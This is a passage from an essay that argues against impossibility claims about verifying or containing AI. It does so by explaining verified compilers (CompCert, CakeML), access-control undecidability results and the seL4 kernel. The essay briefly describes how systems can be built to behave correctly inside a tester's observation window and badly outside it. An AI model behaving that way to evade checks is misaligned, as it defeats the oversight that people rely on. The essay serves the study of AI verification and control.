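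This again rules out a method that works for all statements, but individual statements may still be provable. For example, "In any finite queue, somebody is last" is easy to prove, and it holds for queues of every length. The proof about the summing loop likewise covers lists of every length.

Gumbau Mezquita proves that certifying the safety of one fixed finite structure is decidable, because an algorithm can search it exhaustively (Corollary 2). The preprint explicitly states that this permits verifying a general AGI "for one fixed structure at one instant". It therefore does not claim that its results on fixed systems meet the second condition.

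Gumbau Mezquita's remaining warning is that verification can require too much computation even when it is possible in principle. Chess has only about 10^44 positions and is decidable in principle, but nobody could search them all, and Gumbau Mezquita points out that checking a fixed structure is similarly hopeless in the worst case. However, the size of an exhaustive search is a poor guide to how hard a proof is. There are more than 10^192 possible lists of ten 64-bit numbers, and the half-page proof about the summing loop covers them all without a search.

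### Verifiers that see only part of the behaviour

Gumbau Mezquita also makes an argument about practical verifiers. A bounded verification scheme judges a system only by its behaviour on a finite set of inputs, called the observation window. A scheme is faithful if it approves every system that behaves correctly throughout the window. For every faithful scheme, Gumbau Mezquita constructs a series of unsafe systems that the scheme approves one after another. Each system behaves correctly inside the current window and incorrectly outside it.

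The construction works, and it would work equally well against someone who tested a compiler on a finite set of source files. The important claim for AI is that all verifiers have this limitation. According to Corollary 7, any verifier that finishes in finite time can inspect only a bounded fragment of behaviour, since no algorithm can finish inspecting an infinite domain.

A very simple verifier is a counterexample to this. It compares a program's text with the text of the summing loop and approves the program only if the two are identical. It always finishes, and it never runs the program. Any program it approves adds up every list correctly, because the invariant proof covers all lists. A program built to behave well inside some window and badly outside it has a different text, so the verifier rejects it.

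The text-matching verifier isn't much use, since it approves only one program. A proof checker is far more capable. It takes a program together with a proof, checks each step of the proof, and approves the program if every step is valid. It too finishes in finite time and reaches a conclusion about infinitely many inputs. Corollary 7 is mistaken because a limit on how long a verifier can run is not a limit on what it can conclude.

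Gumbau Mezquita could reply that neither of these verifiers is faithful, since both can reject a program that behaves correctly throughout any chosen window. According to the preprint, an unfaithful scheme gives no ground for trust, because it either never approves anything or rejects a system whose observed behaviour is entirely correct. But rejecting a good program is a different failure from approving a bad one. The eBPF verifier in Linux rejects some safe programs, and people rely on it because its approvals are evidence of safety. A faithful verifier, which must approve whatever looks right in a sample, is bound to be easy to fool.

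The same confusion affects the argument in Gumbau Mezquita's preprint that a supervisor weaker than the system it audits will have blind spots, so an adequate supervisor of an AGI must be an AGI too, with all the same problems. This is plausible for a supervisor that watches behaviour. But a proof checker can be much simpler than the program it helps to verify, because it only has to check each step of the proof. Whoever wrote the proof has already worked out what the program will do.

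### What the arguments show about black-box testing

The statistical barrier and the theorem about observation windows can be read more charitably as results about black-box testing, in which a tester gives a system inputs and observes its outputs without using any knowledge of how it works. Read this way, both results are correct and important. If the possible inputs are unlimited and nothing restricts how the system might behave on the untested ones, no finite number of successful tests amounts to a proof.

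Pérez-Acle's paper helps distinguish this limit from Rice's theorem. Its gatekeeper can read the code and has no time limit, so Pérez-Acle calls the remaining obstruction "computational, not informational". Agarwal's statistical barrier and Gumbau Mezquita's observation windows are informational. They arise because the verifier lacks evidence, and access to the code can remove them.

People who build ordinary software normally have that access. For an AI system, access depends on who the verifier is. An outside auditor who can only send requests to a model over the internet is in the position Agarwal describes, as is a customer of an online sorting service. The company that trained the model has all its parameters. But unlike the threshold system, which has a single parameter whose meaning everybody knows, a large neural network has billions, and nobody chose any of them for a stated reason.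 Even a verifier who reads them all might have no better method than running the network and observing what it does.

In that situation, testing supports only a statistical claim. If a system passes 3,000 independent random tests without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than about one input in 1,000. Agarwal counts such results as useful assurance but not as a certificate. The figure applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the tests. Even a failure rate well below one in 1,000 can mean many failures in a system that answers millions of requests, especially if some users are looking for them.

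Agarwal also writes that to get around the representational barrier, researchers would need a way of analysing a network's internals that gives the same result however its neurons are arranged, and different results whenever two networks differ in alignment. Agarwal considers the first requirement within reach and the second much harder, with partial progress so far from interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside neural networks. Whether that research will succeed is still an empirical question. Neither the trilemma nor the theorem about observation windows gives a reason to think it can't, because neither considers the internals.

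## Verified compilers: what has been proved

Compiler writers dealt with undecidability long before anyone applied it to AI. No general checker for compiler correctness exists, as the example of the compiler with a clock showed, and some questions about the programs that compilers translate are also undecidable. Researchers have still proved whole compilers correct, using proofs that don't require answers to those questions.

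### The full employment theorem

An optimising compiler replaces its input with a smaller or faster program that behaves the same way. A perfect one, Opt, that always returned the smallest equivalent program would solve the halting problem. For any program P and input I, we can write a program Q that takes no input, runs P on I, discards anything P prints, and then stops.

If P never halts on I, Q runs forever in silence. The smallest program that does this is a one-line loop:

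```
again: goto again
```

If P does halt on I, Q stops without having done anything visible, so the smallest equivalent is an empty program. Running Opt on Q would therefore show whether P halts on I. The language may have several equally short endless loops, but one can list them in advance and compare Opt's output with the list. Since no program can decide halting in general, Opt can't exist.

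Every correct compiler produces a larger program than necessary for some input. Somebody can add a special case for that input, which gives a better compiler that is still correct, so there is always more work for compiler writers. Computer scientists call this the full employment theorem for compiler writers.

Deciding whether two programs are equivalent is also impossible in general. Martin, a software engineering academic, gave a short argument for this in an online discussion about compilers. Programs with no input and no output can differ only in whether they terminate, so a general equivalence checker would also decide whether a program terminates.

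A compiler's designers can still prove that a compiled program is equivalent to its source. The compiler constructs the compiled program from the source, and the designers can choose a construction for which they can prove equivalence, so the compiler never has to decide whether two arbitrary programs are equivalent.

### CompCert's theorem

CompCert translates C into assembly code, a readable form of machine instructions. Much operating-system and embedded software is written in C. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes an early version of CompCert, which a team at the French research institute Inria verified with the proof assistant Coq (since renamed Rocq).

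Leroy models the compiler as a function Comp. For a source program S, Comp(S) is either OK(A), where A is the compiled program, or Error. The notation S ⇓ B means that S runs with observable behaviour B. A behaviour records all the program's input and output, and whether it terminates, runs forever or "goes wrong". A program goes wrong when it does something undefined, such as reading past the end of an array, and Wrong is the set of behaviours in which this happens. The theorem is:

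> For all S, A and B ∉ Wrong: if Comp(S) = OK(A) and S ⇓ B, then A ⇓ B.

In words, if CompCert compiles a program without reporting an error, and the source program doesn't go wrong, then the compiled program behaves as the source program does. This formula assumes that each program has only one possible behaviour in a given environment. C leaves some choices open, such as the order in which to evaluate parts of an expression, so the version in CompCert's *Context and motivations* requires the compiled program to behave in one of the ways the source program allows. Running time and memory use don't count as observable behaviour.

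The theorem allows the compiler to return Error for any program. Leroy points out that a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem but be useless. Ordinary testing is needed to find out how many programs the compiler accepts. The proof rules out a compiler that silently produces wrong code.

One consequence is that if every possible behaviour of the source program meets a specification, and none of them goes wrong, then the compiled program meets the specification too. Without such a result, a compiler bug could make the compiled program violate a specification that its source code had been proved to meet.

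### Running two programs side by side

The early CompCert compiled a program to assembly in 14 passes, through eight intermediate languages. Each pass in CompCert has its own proof that it preserves the program's behaviour. Two passes that each preserve behaviour also preserve it when run one after the other, so the proofs combine into a theorem about the whole sequence of passes.

Most of the proofs use a technique called simulation, which compares the program before a pass with the program after it. The proof defines when a state of the first program matches a state of the second, and shows that the two initial states match. It then shows that whenever the first program takes a step from a matching state, the second can take steps with the same input and output, after which their states match again. The match is an invariant, like the one for the summing loop, except that it relates two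 programs.

Register allocation is a good example. Source programs can have any number of variables, but a processor has only a few registers, the fast storage slots inside it, so several variables may have to share one. Take this fragment:

```
x = a + 1
y = x * 2
return y
```

Nothing needs a after the first line or x after the second, so the compiler can put all three variables in a single register r:

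```
r = r + 1
r = r * 2
return r
```

Leroy's invariant requires a variable to equal its register only while the variable is live, meaning that the program might still read its current value. At the start, a is live and r equals a. After the first line, x is live and r equals x. Register r now holds a + 1 and no longer equals a, which the invariant allows because a is no longer live. An invariant that covered every variable would fail at this point. After the second line, y is live and r equals y, so both fragments return the same number.

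Here each step of the original program corresponds to one step of the compiled program. Other passes delete steps, so the original may take a step while the compiled program takes none. If that could continue forever, an original that never stops might be compiled into a program that does. The proof rules this out with a quantity that decreases at every deleted step and can't decrease forever, much like the variant that shows the summing loop ends.

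### Programs whose halting is unknown

CompCert's theorem covers programs whose behaviour nobody can predict. For example, a C program could search the even numbers that fit in 64 bits for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, stopping if it finds one and otherwise starting again from 4. The range goes up to about 1.8 × 10^19, well beyond the numbers anyone has checked, so nobody knows whether the program halts. If CompCert compiles it without an error, the compiled program halts if and only if the source program does.

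The proof can establish this because it only relates the compiler's output to its input. Neither the proof nor the compiler determines what the input program will do. Steps of the source program have matching steps in the compiled program whether or not the run ever ends.

Compiler correctness is undecidable in general, but CompCert's theorem is about one particular compiler. The theorem is also evidence against the remark by Alfonseca and colleagues that formal verification works only for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs. CompCert's inputs are programs in a general-purpose language, and there are infinitely many of them.

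The undecidable questions do affect how good the compiled code is. Take this program, where T is a Turing machine and I is an input to it:

```
x = 7
run T on I
return x
```

If T never halts on I, the program never reads x, and the compiler could use its register for something else. Finding every such opportunity would require solving the halting problem. CompCert instead treats a variable as live if any path through the code reads it, even if no run takes that path. The result may waste a register, but it is never incorrect. Leroy therefore proves only that the computed set of live variables is large enough, not that it is as small as possible.

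The loss of speed was moderate. In Leroy's small set of benchmarks, CompCert's code was on average 12% slower than code from the widely used compiler GCC at its second optimisation level, and more than twice as fast as GCC's code with optimisation off.

Coq accepts only functions that provably terminate, so the verified parts of CompCert must always finish. The developers gave some searches a step limit because proving that they terminate would be laborious. In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) give the example of an analysis of how data flows through a program, which is cut off after 10^12 iterations. They note that a user can't tell a search that never ends from one that takes far too long, so the limit makes no difference in practice.

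### Checking each compilation

A team can also leave the compiler unverified and check its output every time. This is translation validation. A validator takes the source program and the compiled program and returns true if it can establish that they are equivalent. Because equivalence is undecidable, no validator can recognise every equivalent pair, and Leroy requires it to return false whenever it can't tell. The proof then has to cover only the validator:

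> For all S and A: if Validate(S, A) = true, then A preserves the behaviour of S.

An unverified compiler and a verified validator together form a verified compiler in Leroy's sense, provided the combination reports an error whenever the validator returns false. This holds no matter how bad the unverified compiler is.

This works even for the compiler with a clock, which is correct only if a certain Turing machine never halts, and people may never learn whether it does. If the machine does halt and the compiler turns a long program into code that prints 0, the validator rejects that code unless the source program also just prints 0. The combined compiler is therefore provably correct even if nobody settles whether the machine halts. Checking a system's outputs can provide a guarantee about the system, provided that the check never passes a bad output and people can tolerate some false alarms.

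CompCert itself uses this method for the hardest part of register allocation. Two variables that are live at the same time generally need different registers, and finding a good assignment is NP-hard. Unverified code proposes an assignment, and a small verified checker confirms that no two conflicting variables share a register. If the check fails, compilation stops.

Rinard (2026), in *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler*, divides the work in a similar way. Axon is a small programming language, and its compiler first translates a program without optimising it, using fully verified code. Each optimisation must then produce a certificate that the new version preserves the old one's behaviour. If a verified checker rejects the certificate, the compiler discards the optimisation and keeps the slower code, so a bug in an optimisation cannot make the output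 incorrect. The proof also guarantees that the code generator produces a program for every well-formed input, so a compiler that rejected everything would not meet the specification.

### What the proof assumes

Leroy lists what a user of CompCert still has to trust. The formal definitions of C and of the assembly language must match the real languages. The proof doesn't cover the parser that reads the source text, or the assembler and linker that turn assembly code into an executable file. CompCert also relies on a tool that converts the verified Coq functions into the programming language OCaml, and on the OCaml compiler. Finally, Coq might accept a false proof.

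Leroy considers the last of these the smallest worry. Monniaux and Boulmé cite an estimate that researchers find about one critical bug a year in Coq, but they think it very unlikely that CompCert's developers would accidentally exploit one in a way that testing also missed. They report more trouble with how CompCert interprets C. One version applied the wrong rule when a line declared a variable with the same name as an existing one and then used its size. As a result, the compiled program set aside three bytes where the C standard requires four.

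The developers have since reduced the trusted base, for instance by verifying significant parts of the parser. According to CompCert's website, about 90% of the compiler's algorithms are verified.

### What random testing found

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011), from the University of Utah, reports an independent test of where CompCert's bugs were. It describes Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. The team compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared a checksum of the final values of the program's variables. If one compiler's version produced a different checksum from the rest, that compiler was probably at fault. The method needs programs with only one correct meaning, so Csmith had to avoid the 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the C standard and any dependence on the 52 kinds of choice that the standard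 leaves to the compiler.

Over three years the team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Of these, 79 were in GCC and 202 in LLVM, another widely used open-source compiler. Every compiler both crashed and silently produced wrong code when given valid programs.

That includes CompCert. The first silent error appeared in this function:

```
int bar(unsigned x) {
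    return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

The expression in brackets is 0 or 1, so the comparison is true and the function should return 1. When compiled with CompCert, it returned 0. Yang and colleagues found this bug and five like it in the front end, which had no correctness proof. Two other bugs produced an instruction containing the number −44432, which doesn't fit in the 16 bits available for it. CompCert's definition of the assembly language omitted this limit on the assumption that the assembler would catch violations, which it did in both cases.

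In the middle of the compiler, where optimisation happens, Yang and colleagues found bugs in all the other compilers but none in CompCert. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler they had tested in which Csmith could no longer find wrong-code errors, after about six processor-years of testing.

Six years of tests can't prove the absence of bugs, and Csmith didn't generate programs with floating-point numbers, recursion or several other common features. But the bugs it found were in code that the theorem didn't cover, or in a gap in the definition of the assembly language, which is good evidence that the proof kept bugs out of the code it covered. If verification only moved errors into the specification, the verified passes should have had bugs much like those in other compilers.

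Yang and colleagues also faced the halting problem when they tested compilers with Csmith. About 10% of the programs it generated apparently never finished, so the team set time limits. CompCert's theorem also covers programs that run forever, which matters because the team found compilers that turned such programs into ones that stop.

### CakeML compiles its own compiler

CakeML is a version of the functional programming language ML with a verified compiler. According to the CakeML project, the proof extends to machine code for six processor architectures. It also covers the parser and the part of the compiler that works out the type of each expression.

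CakeML addresses a weakness in CompCert's trusted base. CompCert's proof is about functions in Coq, but the program that users run comes out of an ordinary, unverified OCaml compiler. CakeML's developers avoid this by having their compiler compile itself, which programmers call bootstrapping:

1. They write the compiler as a mathematical function in a proof assistant for higher-order logic (HOL) and prove the function correct.
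2. A tool converts the function into a CakeML program and proves that the program computes the same function.
3. They run the compiler function on that program inside the proof assistant, which yields machine code. The correctness theorem applies to this compilation as it does to any other, so the machine code provably implements the compiler.

Users of that machine code don't have to trust any other compiler. They still have to trust the proof assistant and the formal description of the processor, although *The CakeML Project's Quest for Ever Stronger Correctness Theorems* (Myreen, 2021) mentions programs whose proofs extend to the underlying hardware.

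The CakeML compiler can process its own text without producing the contradiction in Turing's proof. That contradiction arises because Halt has to predict what a program will do, and G, when run on itself, does the opposite of what Halt predicts. The CakeML compiler only translates its input, so it makes no prediction that the input could contradict. CakeML also has verified tools that compile new code and install it while a program is running, as *SafeJIT* (2026) points out.

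### Both projects in 2025 and 2026

The CompCert project released version 3.16 in September 2025 and version 3.17 in February 2026. In *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026), AbsInt announced that the compiler had qualified for use with a computer on board ATR 42 and 72 aircraft. For the first time, developers of critical avionics software can claim credit towards certification for using a particular compiler. A proof about the source code can now replace some of the tests they would otherwise run on the compiled code.

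Other verified compilers build on CakeML. The project lists compilers for a Haskell-like language, a systems language and a language for coordinating several communicating programs. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (2025) presents another for Dafny, a language in which programmers write specifications alongside their code.

AI systems now do much of the proving. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote all of Axon's code and proofs in 34 days under Rinard's supervision, and Rinard never examined the verified code. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler* reports that a proof took days with AI assistance, while a similar one took months by hand.

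In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) moved the verified core of CompCert 3.17 from Rocq to another proof assistant, Lean. One expert directed a group of AI agents, which completed all 4,908 required proofs in about six weeks. The agents first translated the definitions and theorem statements, leaving most of the proofs for later. An audit at that stage found that 1,091 of the theorem statements had become the single word True. Lean would have accepted proofs of these, since True is trivially provable, but they would have established nothing about the compiler. Other agents repeatedly compared the translation with the original and repaired it before the main proof work began.

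Axon had a related problem in its register allocator, which used a register that macOS reserves for itself. A test exposed the mistake. Rinard remarks that a correctness proof could easily have missed it, because the machine model described the hardware and had no obvious way to include a rule imposed by the operating system. A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a given statement, but people still have to check that the statement is the one they want.

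### A faithful copy of a harmful program

For a compiler, a statement of correct behavior is unusually easy to find. The source program determines what the compiled program should do, and the C standard describes in a few hundred pages what C source programs mean. Turning the standard into a formal definition took years of work, and errors remained, but nobody had to decide what makes a program good.

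CompCert's proof therefore doesn't establish whether the programs it compiles are safe. HaltHarm, the program that simulates a Turing machine and then harms people if the machine halts, could be written in C. CompCert would translate it faithfully, and the compiled version would be as dangerous as the source. When a compiled program is provably safe, the guarantee comes from a separate proof about its source code, which CompCert's theorem extends to the compiled code.

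Harmlessness is still arguably harder to prove than faithful translation. An AI system usually has no source program that defines the right behaviour, so its developers would need another kind of specification.

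## Verified kernels, which run programs nobody has checked

Unlike a compiler, which only translates programs, an operating system runs them, often many at once and for people who have no reason to trust each other. Its kernel therefore has to keep each program away from data that belongs to the others. The kernel's designers can specify this without knowing what any of the programs is for, because the specification only has to state what no program may do to another without permission.

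Researchers in this field have known of an impossibility proof about their subject since 1976, forty years before the first version of *Superintelligence cannot be contained*.

### A Turing machine made of access rights

In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman use a table called an access matrix to record who may do what. Each row stands for a subject, typically a running program, and each column for an object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. Subjects also count as objects, because one program can have rights over another.

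Programs change the matrix through a fixed list of commands. A command can test whether certain rights are present in certain cells. If they are, it carries out a few basic operations, each of which enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. Commands contain no loops. In one example, two programs called Sam and Joe start with no rights at all. Sam creates two files, Code and Data, and so becomes their owner. Sam then gives Joe the right to execute Code and to read Data:

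| | Sam | Joe | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam | | | own | own |
| Joe | | | execute | read |

Before giving away a right, an owner would like to know where it could end up. Harrison and colleagues ask whether, given the commands and a starting matrix, any sequence of commands can enter a particular right in a cell that didn't contain it before. If none can, the system is safe for that right.

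To prove that no algorithm answers this question in every case, they build a protection system that behaves like a Turing machine. Each cell of the machine's tape becomes a subject. The first subject owns the second, the second owns the third, and so on, which keeps the cells in order. The symbol on a cell becomes a right that the subject has to itself. The machine's current state is also a right, and it belongs to the subject whose cell the machine is reading. If the tape reads W, X, Y, Z and the machine is in state q at the second cell, the matrix is:

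| | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | W | own | | |
| s2 | | X, q | own | |
| s3 | | | Y | own |
| s4 | | | | Z, end |

Suppose that a machine in state q that reads X must write V, switch to state p and move left. The protection system then needs this command:

```
command move(s, s'):
    if own is in (s, s') and q and X are in (s', s'):
        delete q and X from (s', s')
        enter V into (s', s')
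        enter p into (s, s)
```

The command, when applied to s1 and s2, changes the second cell to V and puts the state p at the first. Similar commands handle the machine's other moves, and one of them creates a new subject when the machine moves past the last cell it has used so far. At most one command applies at any time, so the matrix follows the machine step by step. If f is the machine's final state, the right f enters the matrix exactly when the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that decided safety for every protection system would therefore solve the halting problem.

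Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found two errors in the 1976 paper outside its undecidability theorem. The theorem itself needed only a small repair, for machines that start in their final state.

Even for a single protection system, no algorithm can decide safety for every starting matrix if the system simulates a universal machine. The commands stay the same, and the starting matrix contains whatever program the machine is to run. Alfonseca and colleagues use the same idea in Assumption 2, where any question left open about a program that a single superintelligence could run is also open about the superintelligence itself.

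Real computers can hold only a limited number of objects, which makes safety decidable in principle. Harrison and colleagues show that this limit helps very little, because even without commands that create objects, deciding safety is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Problems that hard probably take exponential time in the worst case.

### A comparison with grammars

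Harrison and colleagues did not conclude that verifying an operating system was hopeless. They compared their theorem with an older one about grammars, the rules that define which texts are valid programs in a programming language. A grammar is ambiguous if it allows some text to be read in two ways, as when "8 − 4 − 2" could mean (8 − 4) − 2 or 8 − (4 − 2). No algorithm can tell, for every context-free grammar (the usual kind), whether it is ambiguous. But people can write a grammar for a particular language, such as Algol, and prove it unambiguous.

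Language designers can also use the LR(k) test to prove that many grammars are unambiguous. A grammar that fails may still be unambiguous, but most programming languages have a grammar that passes.

By the same reasoning, the theorem about access rights doesn't rule out proving that a particular configuration of a particular system is safe, or finding an algorithm that works for a whole class of systems. Harrison and colleagues wrote that the result "should not dampen the spirits" of people who verify operating systems, because it only means that they must consider restricted or individual cases, as they had undoubtedly realised already. CSER made essentially the same point about AI 45 years later.

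They were much less confident of finding a class of protection systems as useful as the LR(k) grammars. Their algorithm covered only systems in which every command performs a single operation. That excludes even their simplified model of UNIX, where creating a file takes one operation to make it and another to record its owner. They had tried to extend the algorithm and failed.

Despite these explanations, other researchers read too much into the theorem. In discretionary access control, the owner of a file decides who else may use it, as in the example with Sam and Joe. Li and Tripunitara (2005), in *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, describe an "apparently prevailing myth" that safety is undecidable in such systems. A 2004 paper had used this belief to justify a new kind of access control. Li and Tripunitara trace the mistake to equating discretionary access control with the general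 model from 1976, which can represent many systems that nobody would call discretionary. For the Graham-Denning scheme, an early and influential design, they give an algorithm that decides safety in time proportional to the cube of the input size. Here too, people had wrongly applied a theorem about a very broad class of systems to a narrower class within it.

### Rules too weak to simulate a Turing machine

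According to *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980), the take-grant model was a response to the negative result of 1976. Snyder and Richard Lipton introduced the model in the 1970s. It is a good example of following Lipton's advice to look carefully at the methods that an impossibility proof doesn't cover.

The model represents a system as a graph. Each point is a subject or an object, and an arrow from one point to another carries a label listing the rights that the first has to the second. Two of the possible rights are "take" and "grant". Instead of letting designers write any commands they like, the model has four fixed rules:

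- Take: if x has the take right to y, x can copy any right that y has.
- Grant: if x has the grant right to y, x can give y any right that x has.
- Create: x can create a new subject or object and have any rights to it.
- Remove: x can give up any of its own rights.

Rights can travel further under these rules than the arrows suggest. Suppose that a has the grant right to c, and c has some right to b that a would like to have. It seems that a can only give things to c and not receive anything. But in an example of Snyder's, the two cooperate as follows:

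1. a creates a new object d, with take and grant rights to it.
2. a gives c the grant right to d.
3. c gives d its right to b.
4. a takes the right to b from d.

A similar trick works for a take arrow that points the wrong way. So if every point in the graph is a subject and all of them cooperate, the direction of the arrows makes no difference. A subject can then acquire a right exactly when a chain of take and grant arrows connects it to a subject that already has that right. A computer can check this by following the arrows, in time proportional to the size of the graph. The condition is more complicated for graphs that also contain passive objects, but Snyder reports that testing it still takes linear time.

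Subjects can create any number of new objects, so the system can reach infinitely many graphs. The test can ignore nearly all of them because unconnected groups of points never become connected. A take or a grant only adds an arrow between two points already connected through a third, and a new point is connected only to its creator.

Harrison and colleagues could simulate a Turing machine because they were free to write a command for each of the machine's moves. The take-grant rules are fixed, so nobody can do that with them. Designers therefore can't express every policy they might want, although Snyder considers the model rich enough for many kinds of sharing.

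### Capabilities in seL4

seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that leaves as much as possible to ordinary programs. Device drivers and file systems run outside it, without its special privileges. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts its size at 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, whereas mainstream operating systems have tens of millions.

A program running on seL4 needs a capability for everything it does outside its own computation. A capability is a record that identifies an object and lists what the holder may do with it. Capabilities are stored in memory that only the kernel can change. To send a message, for instance, a program asks the kernel to use a particular capability. The kernel looks it up and refuses the request if the capability doesn't include the right to send.

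Capabilities also control memory. After starting up, the kernel gives all the free memory to the first program, which can divide it among others. To have the kernel create something, such as a new thread, a program has to supply the memory from its own share. One program therefore can't use up the memory the kernel needs to serve the rest.

Elkaduwe, Klein and Elphinstone, in *Verified Protection Model of the seL4 Microkernel*, use a variant of the take-grant model to describe how capabilities spread. It has no take rule, because in seL4 a capability spreads only if its holder passes it on. Creating an object requires a capability for unused memory. The remove rule deletes a whole capability, since the kernel never edits one. The kernel can also withdraw many capabilities at once, which is equivalent to repeated removals.

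Elkaduwe and colleagues proved that safety is decidable in this model and checked the proof with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. They also proved that whoever sets up the system can divide it into isolated subsystems. The programs in a subsystem can't gain authority beyond what it received at the start, whatever they do, and this includes authority over more physical memory. If one of these programs is an entire older operating system that manages its memory badly, the damage stays inside its subsystem.

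At that stage the result applied only to a model of the kernel. Elkaduwe and colleagues said that connecting it to the kernel's actual code was a longer-term goal.

### From the specification to the machine code

The team finished the central proof about the code on 29 July 2009. It proves functional correctness, meaning that the kernel's C code does only what its specification allows. The specification describes how each request from a program should change the kernel's state. The proof uses refinement, which means showing that for every step the C code can take, the specification permits a corresponding step. CompCert's proofs compare a program before and after translation in much the same way.

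Once the team had this result, anyone who wanted to know how the kernel behaves could reason about the specification and ignore the code. But a kernel could faithfully implement a specification that allowed programs to read each other's files. Heiser points out that no proof can establish that a specification has every property people expect of it, because their expectations are informal. The seL4 team therefore stated some of the most important expectations precisely and proved that the specification meets them. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* lists three:

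- Integrity: a program can't change data without authorisation.
- Availability: a program can't interfere with other programs' access to resources.
- Confidentiality: a program can't learn information from another without authorisation.

These properties carry over to the C code because of the refinement proof.

Confidentiality is harder to define than integrity, because a program can learn something without reading any forbidden data, for example by noticing that a shared resource has run out. The usual definition compares two runs of the system that differ only in what program A does. If A isn't permitted to send information to program B, either directly or through other programs, B must observe exactly the same things in both runs. In slides from 2013, NICTA, the Australian research centre where the team worked, presented a theorem of this kind for the kernel's 8,830 lines of C and described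 it as the first for a general-purpose kernel.

The team's article in Communications of the ACM, *seL4: Formal Verification of an Operating-System Kernel*, assumed that the compiler correctly translated the kernel's C code into machine code. The team later removed that assumption for some processors through translation validation, using automatic tools to prove that the compiled kernel does what the C code does. They can therefore compile seL4 with GCC, which nobody has verified, without trusting it.

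### Assumptions, and the bugs found in them

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what users must still trust. The hardware must work as the formal model describes. About 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors, and a similar number on others, must be correct, as must roughly 1,200 lines that start the kernel. The proofs also don't cover how the processor's caches, its small, fast stores of recently used data, are managed. Devices that can write directly to memory must be absent or behave properly, since they could otherwise overwrite the kernel. The confidentiality proofs cover only the channels that information could leak through in the hardware model, which doesn't include timing.

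The kernel's guarantees also depend on how the system is configured. The integrity theorem doesn't protect two programs that are supposed to be isolated if the configuration gives them write access to each other's memory. In some configurations, a verified program sets up the capabilities at startup from a written description.

The seL4 Foundation reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. During the same period, people found defects in configurations of the kernel that the proofs don't cover, although fewer than in normal software. The comparison is useful because the verified and unverified versions come from the same project and share much of their code. Careful programming probably explains why both have few defects, but it doesn't explain why people have found them only in the unverified versions.

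The verified configurations can still have bugs. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes one that could crash the whole system on 32-bit Arm processors. A program with certain capabilities could make the kernel perform cache maintenance on memory that was no longer in use. The kernel didn't check for this, and the operation caused a fault inside the kernel. Every earlier version had the bug, including the verified ones, where the proof didn't rule it out because it assumed that cache maintenance worked.

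The next release, 17.0.0, followed an audit of the code that the proofs don't cover. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* credits the AI company Anthropic with reporting several of the problems. As with CompCert, the bugs were in what people had assumed rather than proved. Such bugs matter more in a kernel, because it may run hostile programs written to exploit them.

### What the proofs cover in 2026

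The proofs apply to particular versions of seL4 on particular processors, and the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* gives the details for each. Later in 2026, Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of the verification work, completed two more proofs. The first established functional correctness for a real-time version on RISC-V, an open processor design. The second established confidentiality for 64-bit Arm, the architecture of most smartphones. According to the announcement, *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*, the confidentiality result completed the proof that the kernel's code isolates the programs running on that architecture, under the listed assumptions.

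| Version of seL4 | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | proved | proved | proved |
| 32-bit Arm with support for virtual machines | proved | not listed | not listed |
| 64-bit Arm | proved | proved | proved |
| 64-bit RISC-V | proved | proved | proved |
| 64-bit RISC-V, real-time version | proved | not listed | not listed |
| 64-bit Intel | proved | not listed | not listed |

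The Foundation lists the machine-code proof only for 32-bit Arm, on one board. On Intel processors, the correctness proof leaves out the "fast path", an optimised route through the kernel for common requests. None of the results covers a kernel running on several processor cores, although Heiser writes that this work is under way. Most phones and laptops have several cores, so the kernel as verified would use only a fraction of their processing power.

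### Does running any program make a difference?

The first of the five proposed differences between AI and ordinary software is Assumption 2, that a superintelligence must be able to run any program. This assumption answers the parity argument only if it is false of verified software and rules out a proof about one particular system.

A computer with seL4 also runs any program that its users load. Some of these programs may be malicious, and one may be a complete copy of Linux in a virtual machine. Suppose that somebody loads the following program, where T is a Turing machine, I is an input to it, and A is an address in memory that belongs to another program:

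```
run T on I
write 0 to address A
```

The program tries to overwrite the other program's data if and only if T halts on I, so no algorithm can decide, for every T and I, whether the program will try. But if the program has no capability for the memory at A, the integrity theorem guarantees that any attempt will fail, so the data is safe whether or not T halts.

The proof can cover every program because it doesn't depend on any particular program's code. A hosted program can only execute ordinary instructions or make requests to the kernel. The hardware confines the instructions to memory that the kernel has made available to the program, and the proof allows for them changing that memory in any way. The proof also covers every possible request. If neither kind of step can violate integrity, no sequence of steps can, regardless of its length or which program produces it. This is an invariant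 argument, like the one for the summing loop.

The control strategy in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Control(R, D), has to determine whether a run will do harm before allowing it to begin, so it must predict what an arbitrary program will do. seL4 instead lets the program start and checks each request as it arrives. Checking whether a capability permits a request takes a short table lookup, which always finishes.

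So the first proposed difference fails both conditions. Verified software already runs arbitrary programs, and this didn't prevent a proof about that software.

Alfonseca and colleagues could reply that they assume the superintelligence can carry out at least one operation that harms humans, as well as run programs. Suppose a program on seL4 holds a capability for a motor that could injure somebody, and its second line starts the motor. The kernel will permit this because the program is authorised. Whether anyone gets hurt then depends on whether T halts, and no algorithm can settle that for every T and I.

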